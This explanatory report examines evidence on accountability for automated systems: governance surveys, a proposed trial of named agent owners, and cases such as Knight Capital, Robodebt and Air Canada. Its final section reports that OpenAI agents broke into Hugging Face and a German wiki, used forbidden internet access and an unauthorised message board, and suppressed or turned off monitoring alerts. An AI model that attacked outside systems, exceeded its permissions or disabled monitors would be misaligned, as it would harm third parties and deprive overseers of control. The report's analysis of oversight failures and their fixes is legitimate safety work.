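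A worker who cannot name an owner may be badly informed, but an owner whom staff cannot find will hear about fewer errors. Greenberg also reports that only 18% of organisations measure agents' errors, so most could not tell whether appointing an owner had reduced them.

*Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025) surveyed about 800 senior managers at large American companies for the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective. ITPro cites it as showing that a third of companies have no individual accountable for AI. In the survey's own table, 38% of companies had no chief AI officer or similar role (31% planned to create one and 7% did not). Another 60% had such a role, and more than half of these had added the duty to an existing job.

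A chief AI officer may have little responsibility. Although 60% of companies had one, only 26% said that a specific executive was responsible for their AI strategy, while 61% named an existing team. The figures also depend on how the role is defined. *76% of Firms Appoint Chief AI Officers* (Rallies, 2026) reports that IBM found a chief AI officer in 26% of organisations in 2025 and 76% in 2026.

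Even a chief AI officer with real power is too remote to notice a bad line in a refund agent's instructions. It is more relevant that only 28% of organisations can trace what an agent did back to a human sponsor or to the original request. Forkast attributes this figure to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group.

For *Agentic AI at Scale*, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches, and 69% agreed while 25% disagreed. Jai Ganesh of Harman International, who agreed, argued that firms must spell out for agents the limits that human employees would understand from context. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG countered that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai thought that calls for new models often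 help firms avoid naming one accountable person.

The two sides are closer than the vote suggests, because a firm can write down an agent's limits and also name a person to answer for them. The voters were invited experts, and they were not asked whether either approach reduces errors. Boston Consulting Group advises companies on management, so it has an interest in the answer.

### Surveys that link governance to incidents

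Organisations are quickly adding human checks on agents. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, the share requiring a person to validate agents' output rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later. Its competitor Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear limits, monitoring and audit trails. Both firms sell advice on governing agents. Neither figure measures how many errors the checks catch. In Anthropic's test, people validating an agent's actions approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

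IBM, which sells AI governance software, made a more direct comparison in a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* reports that 77% of them said adoption was outpacing governance. Their organisations had an average of 54 incidents involving agents in a year. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports that organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents.

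The direction of that result is believable, since a payment cap inside the software works even when nobody is watching. But Rallies' *IBM Study* reports that the same organisations had 18% higher profit margins. Controls on agents are unlikely to account for all of that, and well-managed companies may simply have better controls, fewer incidents and higher profits. Firms may also count incidents differently, since one may record an incident when software blocks a wrong payment while another records nothing.

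Other sponsors have similar interests. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, concludes in *The State of AI 2026* (2026) that governance, not more models, will close the gap between companies' confidence and their record of incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, which sells security training, says in *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) that agent incidents are common in large companies. McKinsey, a consultancy, assessed about 500 organisations for *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) using answers from people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, some of whom were in effect rating their own work. Asana's *State of AI at Work 2025* (2025) makes the strongest claim, that organisations scaling agents are 46% more likely to see productivity gains "because" of the infrastructure they built. A survey taken at one time can show that infrastructure and productivity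 gains are correlated, but not that the infrastructure caused the gains.

Such surveys can mislead even when everyone answers honestly. In an invented example, two retailers each handle 130,000 refund claims a quarter, and each has an agent that gets 2% of them, or 2,600, wrong. The first retailer has a named owner and an auditor who re-decides 3,000 claims and finds 60 errors. The second has no owner and learns of 20 errors from complaints. A survey would show three times as many errors at the retailer with an owner, purely because of reporting bias.

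The second retailer then has many errors in December and appoints an owner in January because of them. A survey that spring would again link owners with errors, but this time the errors led to the appointment, which is reverse causation.

A third retailer had no owner for its agent, which failed so badly that the firm switched it off. The firm therefore no longer appears in surveys of companies that use agents. This selection effect makes the remaining firms without agent owners look safer than they were.

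### A staggered rollout of named owners

A large retailer could avoid most of these problems by appointing owners in a random order. Suppose it has refund desks in 12 countries, each with its own copy of the agent and its own instructions. In January, no desk has an owner, meaning a single person who answers for it. Each month from February to July, the retailer picks two desks at random and gives each an owner, so all 12 have one by July.

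The owner's role has to be the same at every desk that has one. Each owner can change the agent's instructions or suspend it, and their appraisal depends on the audited results. From January, an auditor re-decides a random sample of claims from every desk without knowing which desks have owners. Auditing all desks equally prevents those with owners from looking worse only because of closer scrutiny.

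In March, four desks have owners and eight do not, but all 12 face the same season. If the retailer also installs new versions of the model everywhere on the same day, neither the season nor the model can explain a difference between the two groups. The analysis can use the equation

$$y_{dt}=\alpha_d+\gamma_t+\beta\,O_{dt}+\varepsilon_{dt}$$

where *y* is the error rate at desk *d* in month *t*, and *O* is 1 if the desk has an owner and 0 if it does not. The term *α* allows for desks that always have harder claims, *γ* allows for months that are bad everywhere, and *ε* is chance variation. The effect of having an owner is *β*, so a value of −0.5 percentage points would mean 50 fewer errors in every 10,000 claims.

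The auditor would need to re-decide about 68,000 claims over the seven months to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. That is roughly three times as many as in a simple comparison of two equal groups, because the analysis has to separate the owners' effect from differences between desks and between months. At five minutes per claim, the work would take about 5,700 hours, which only a very large company or a group of companies could justify. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 15,000 claims and 1,200 hours. Both estimates assume that no desk has good or bad months of its own for unrelated reasons. If some do, the trial needs more desks.

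A simple comparison, in which half the desks have no owner throughout the trial, would be cheaper, but managers who already believe in named owners may refuse it. The staggered version also lets the retailer train two owners at a time.

The desks should not share improvements during the trial. If the owner in France corrects a badly worded instruction and the Spanish desk copies the correction before it has an owner, the trial will underestimate the effect of having an owner. Owners also need time to find faults, so the retailer should estimate their effect separately for each month. It should also count the claims the agent passes to staff, because an owner could reduce the agent's errors by making it pass on every difficult claim.

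With only 12 desks, one unusual country could produce an apparent effect. The retailer can check for this by recalculating *β* for thousands of other orders the draw might have produced. If many of them give an effect as large as the real order's, the result could easily be due to chance.

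## What audits, official inquiries and court cases show

Until a company runs a trial like that, laws in force and systems that have failed offer another kind of evidence. Auditors, courts and commissions of inquiry can often compel people to hand over documents that researchers would not otherwise see.

### Laws that require audits and assessments

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

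The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.80. American employment lawyers often treat anything lower as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The Danish recruitment software described earlier, whose top recommendations scored 0.70 on a similar measure, could comply by publishing that figure.

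For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for the required audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results with employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both.

The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that dominate or overrule other factors in a hiring decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An employer without a report may use no such software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the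 law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looks suspiciously good. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in auditing said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish them, because a bad ratio can help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

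The city did little to check which companies were complying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real, the department caught about 6% of them.

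Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. There was a forum, in Bovens's terms, but most applicants who phoned would not have reached it. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include routing complaints properly and asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

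Neither investigation measured whether New York employers discriminate less than they did before the law. Even if every employer had published a report, the ratios from before July 2023 would be unknown. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly its human recruiters choose, and no law requires the employer to publish that. A city planning a similar law could learn more by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, before and after the law takes effect. It could do the same in a city without such a law and compare the results.

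A Canadian federal directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a new automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire that determines the system's impact level, from I to IV. Departments have stricter duties at higher levels, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results of the assessment.

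In 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues published a register of about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used or tested. At the time, the government had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools fell outside the directive, which did not cover older systems or those that make no decisions about people, so the gap is not a rate of non-compliance. The Treasury Board, which oversees the directive, reviews it periodically and in 2023 extended it to decisions about the government's own staff. The register and the reviews mainly concern which systems the directive covers and what departments must do. They do not measure whether departments that completed an assessment made fewer wrong decisions afterwards.

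### A trading limit that no software enforced

Since 2011, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required American stockbrokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million after its software sent large numbers of unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The SEC described what went wrong in an order of October 2013, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

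A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The eighth server ran old code that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades and built up positions worth about $6.65 billion.

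Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received these positions, but had not connected the limit to any software that could stop the orders. Staff were supposed to watch the firm's positions on a screen. The retailer's daily cap of £60,000 would fail in the same way if it were written into the refund policy but not the payment system.

Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. They had the power to intervene but did not yet understand the fault, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

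The certificate that Knight's chief executive had signed in March 2012 stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he had not noticed it. An executive's signature can reduce errors only if someone has to test the controls before he signs. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a system used test data to trade. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

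Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The firm itself bore the trading loss, which was about 38 times as large as the penalty, so weak liability cannot explain the failure. Knight lacked a working automatic limit.

### Years of warnings in Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian and Dutch governments took years to stop automated decisions that harmed their citizens. Neither used AI agents. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme applied a simple calculation to welfare records, and the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Both cases still show that warnings may not stop a harmful system quickly when other people have reasons to keep it running.

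Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then received benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income. The scheme would assign them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, so they would appear to have been overpaid. Staff had previously done more to check such mismatches, but under Robodebt people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The Federal Court found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people without a valid legal basis.

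The Dutch scandal had more to do with the law and how officials applied it. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The risk model affected which parents officials scrutinised, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Staff checked the claims it flagged, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that they received no explanation of why a claim had a high score, so they could not easily question the score.

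A royal commission investigated Robodebt and reported in 2023. A Dutch parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it | Ministers and the heads of two departments | Ministers and senior tax officials; parliament and the highest administrative court could have softened the rules |
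| Early warnings | Government lawyers in late 2014, before it began; tribunal rulings from 2017 | A lawyer inside the tax authority in March 2017; the national ombudsman in August 2017 |
| When the practice ended | November 2019, about five years after the first of these warnings | October 2019, more than two years after the first of these warnings |
| Who answered | The state repaid the money and compensated victims; an inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct | A junior minister resigned in 2019 and the whole cabinet in January 2021; the tax authority paid a fine; the state compensated victims |

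In both countries, the people who gave early warnings had no power to stop the practice. In Australia, those who could have stopped it had reason not to look closely, because the 2015 budget already included large expected savings. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why officials had stopped saying that the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman who examined the scheme in 2017.

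In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, and because the ruling bound it only in that case, it could go on using the same calculation for everyone else. A retailer could likewise compensate every customer who complains about a wrongful refusal and leave the agent's faulty instruction in place. Its owner should therefore have to report the compensation paid, the cause of each upheld complaint and how many other customers that cause affected.

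The political consequences were more severe in the Netherlands, but they came after the harm, and Mark Rutte led both the cabinet that resigned and the next one. Compensation took even longer than stopping the practice. The Dutch state was still settling claims in 2025, when Australia agreed to pay Robodebt victims a further A$475 million. Such payments and resignations may make future governments more careful, but neither inquiry could measure that.

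### The Air Canada ruling

The Air Canada case concerned a chatbot, not an AI agent. In November 2022, the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. When Moffatt sent a screenshot in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline could update it, but the airline still refused the refund.

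Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this a "remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

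The ruling settled who was responsible to Moffatt, about 15 months after he received the wrong advice. It does not bind other courts, and Rivers did not have to establish how many other passengers got the same answer. An award this small gives an airline little reason to find out, unless many customers sue or the publicity costs it more than the award.

### Attacks by OpenAI's agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved real AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had itself detected an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had also told law enforcement, without knowing whose agents they were. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI's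 own security alert had come on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, OpenAI admitted that the incident "should never have occurred". It took responsibility as a company and named no individual. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related fault on 5 July did not know what these findings meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs.

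OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It may give less warning of future incidents, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must report concerns, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before they stop it, which removes one reason for delay. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for more of its training and testing. In August, its largest planned training run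 was still on hold.

OpenAI allowed some outside scrutiny. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators could ask questions and publish criticism but could not impose a penalty.

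A second incident cast doubt on OpenAI's openness. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. The activity had begun in May, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed its agents' involvement and said that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents. According to Fortune (2026), it did not say when it had learned of the wiki incident. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

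On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models. Any employee can now flag an incident for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, and still decides which incidents to disclose.

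State governments have started to act as a more powerful forum. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for an account. Alabama had joined a similar demand and then issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

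California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to change the company's practices. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A court has yet to judge the allegations, but they rest on existing state law and do not depend on Congress passing the AI Agent Accountability Act.

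It is too early to say whether OpenAI's changes have made its agents safer. According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The new controls may have had gaps, or staff may have been looking harder and finding existing faults.

### Why failures do not give a rate

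The Knight case shows that a chief executive's certificate does not guarantee working controls. A case can also reveal a missing control that other firms can then check for in their own systems. Knight's limit, for example, was not connected to its trading software.

But because inquiries follow failures, they cannot show how much harm a safeguard prevents, and they can make a useful one look worthless. In an invented example, five of 1,000 brokers that certify their controls have a disaster, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar brokers that do not. Certification might be preventing three-quarters of disasters. Yet an inquiry into any of the five would find a signed certificate and a large loss, and someone who read only those reports would probably conclude that certificates were useless.

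California's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. As with the public reports of damaged files, a failure rate can't be calculated from this count without the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI warned that its six published reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to Gulf News.

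Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter, which makes Knight's 97 emails look damning now. Their value as a warning depends on how many similar emails staff received on ordinary mornings. If staff received about a hundred every day, they would have learned little from another batch, but if they normally received none, a simple program that counted the emails could have alerted them before trading began.

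Investigating a failure can, however, lead to an experiment that does measure rates. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. The test compares technical controls, so it does not measure the effect of the new rules on responsibility.

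The retailer could collect similar evidence by recording what its safeguards stop. Suppose the daily cap holds back 400 payments in a year and an auditor finds that 90 of them were fraudulent. If no other check would have caught those 90, the retailer can add up their value to estimate how much the cap saved. It should also count the honest customers who had to wait for the other 310 payments. The estimate leaves out any fraud that the cap deterred.
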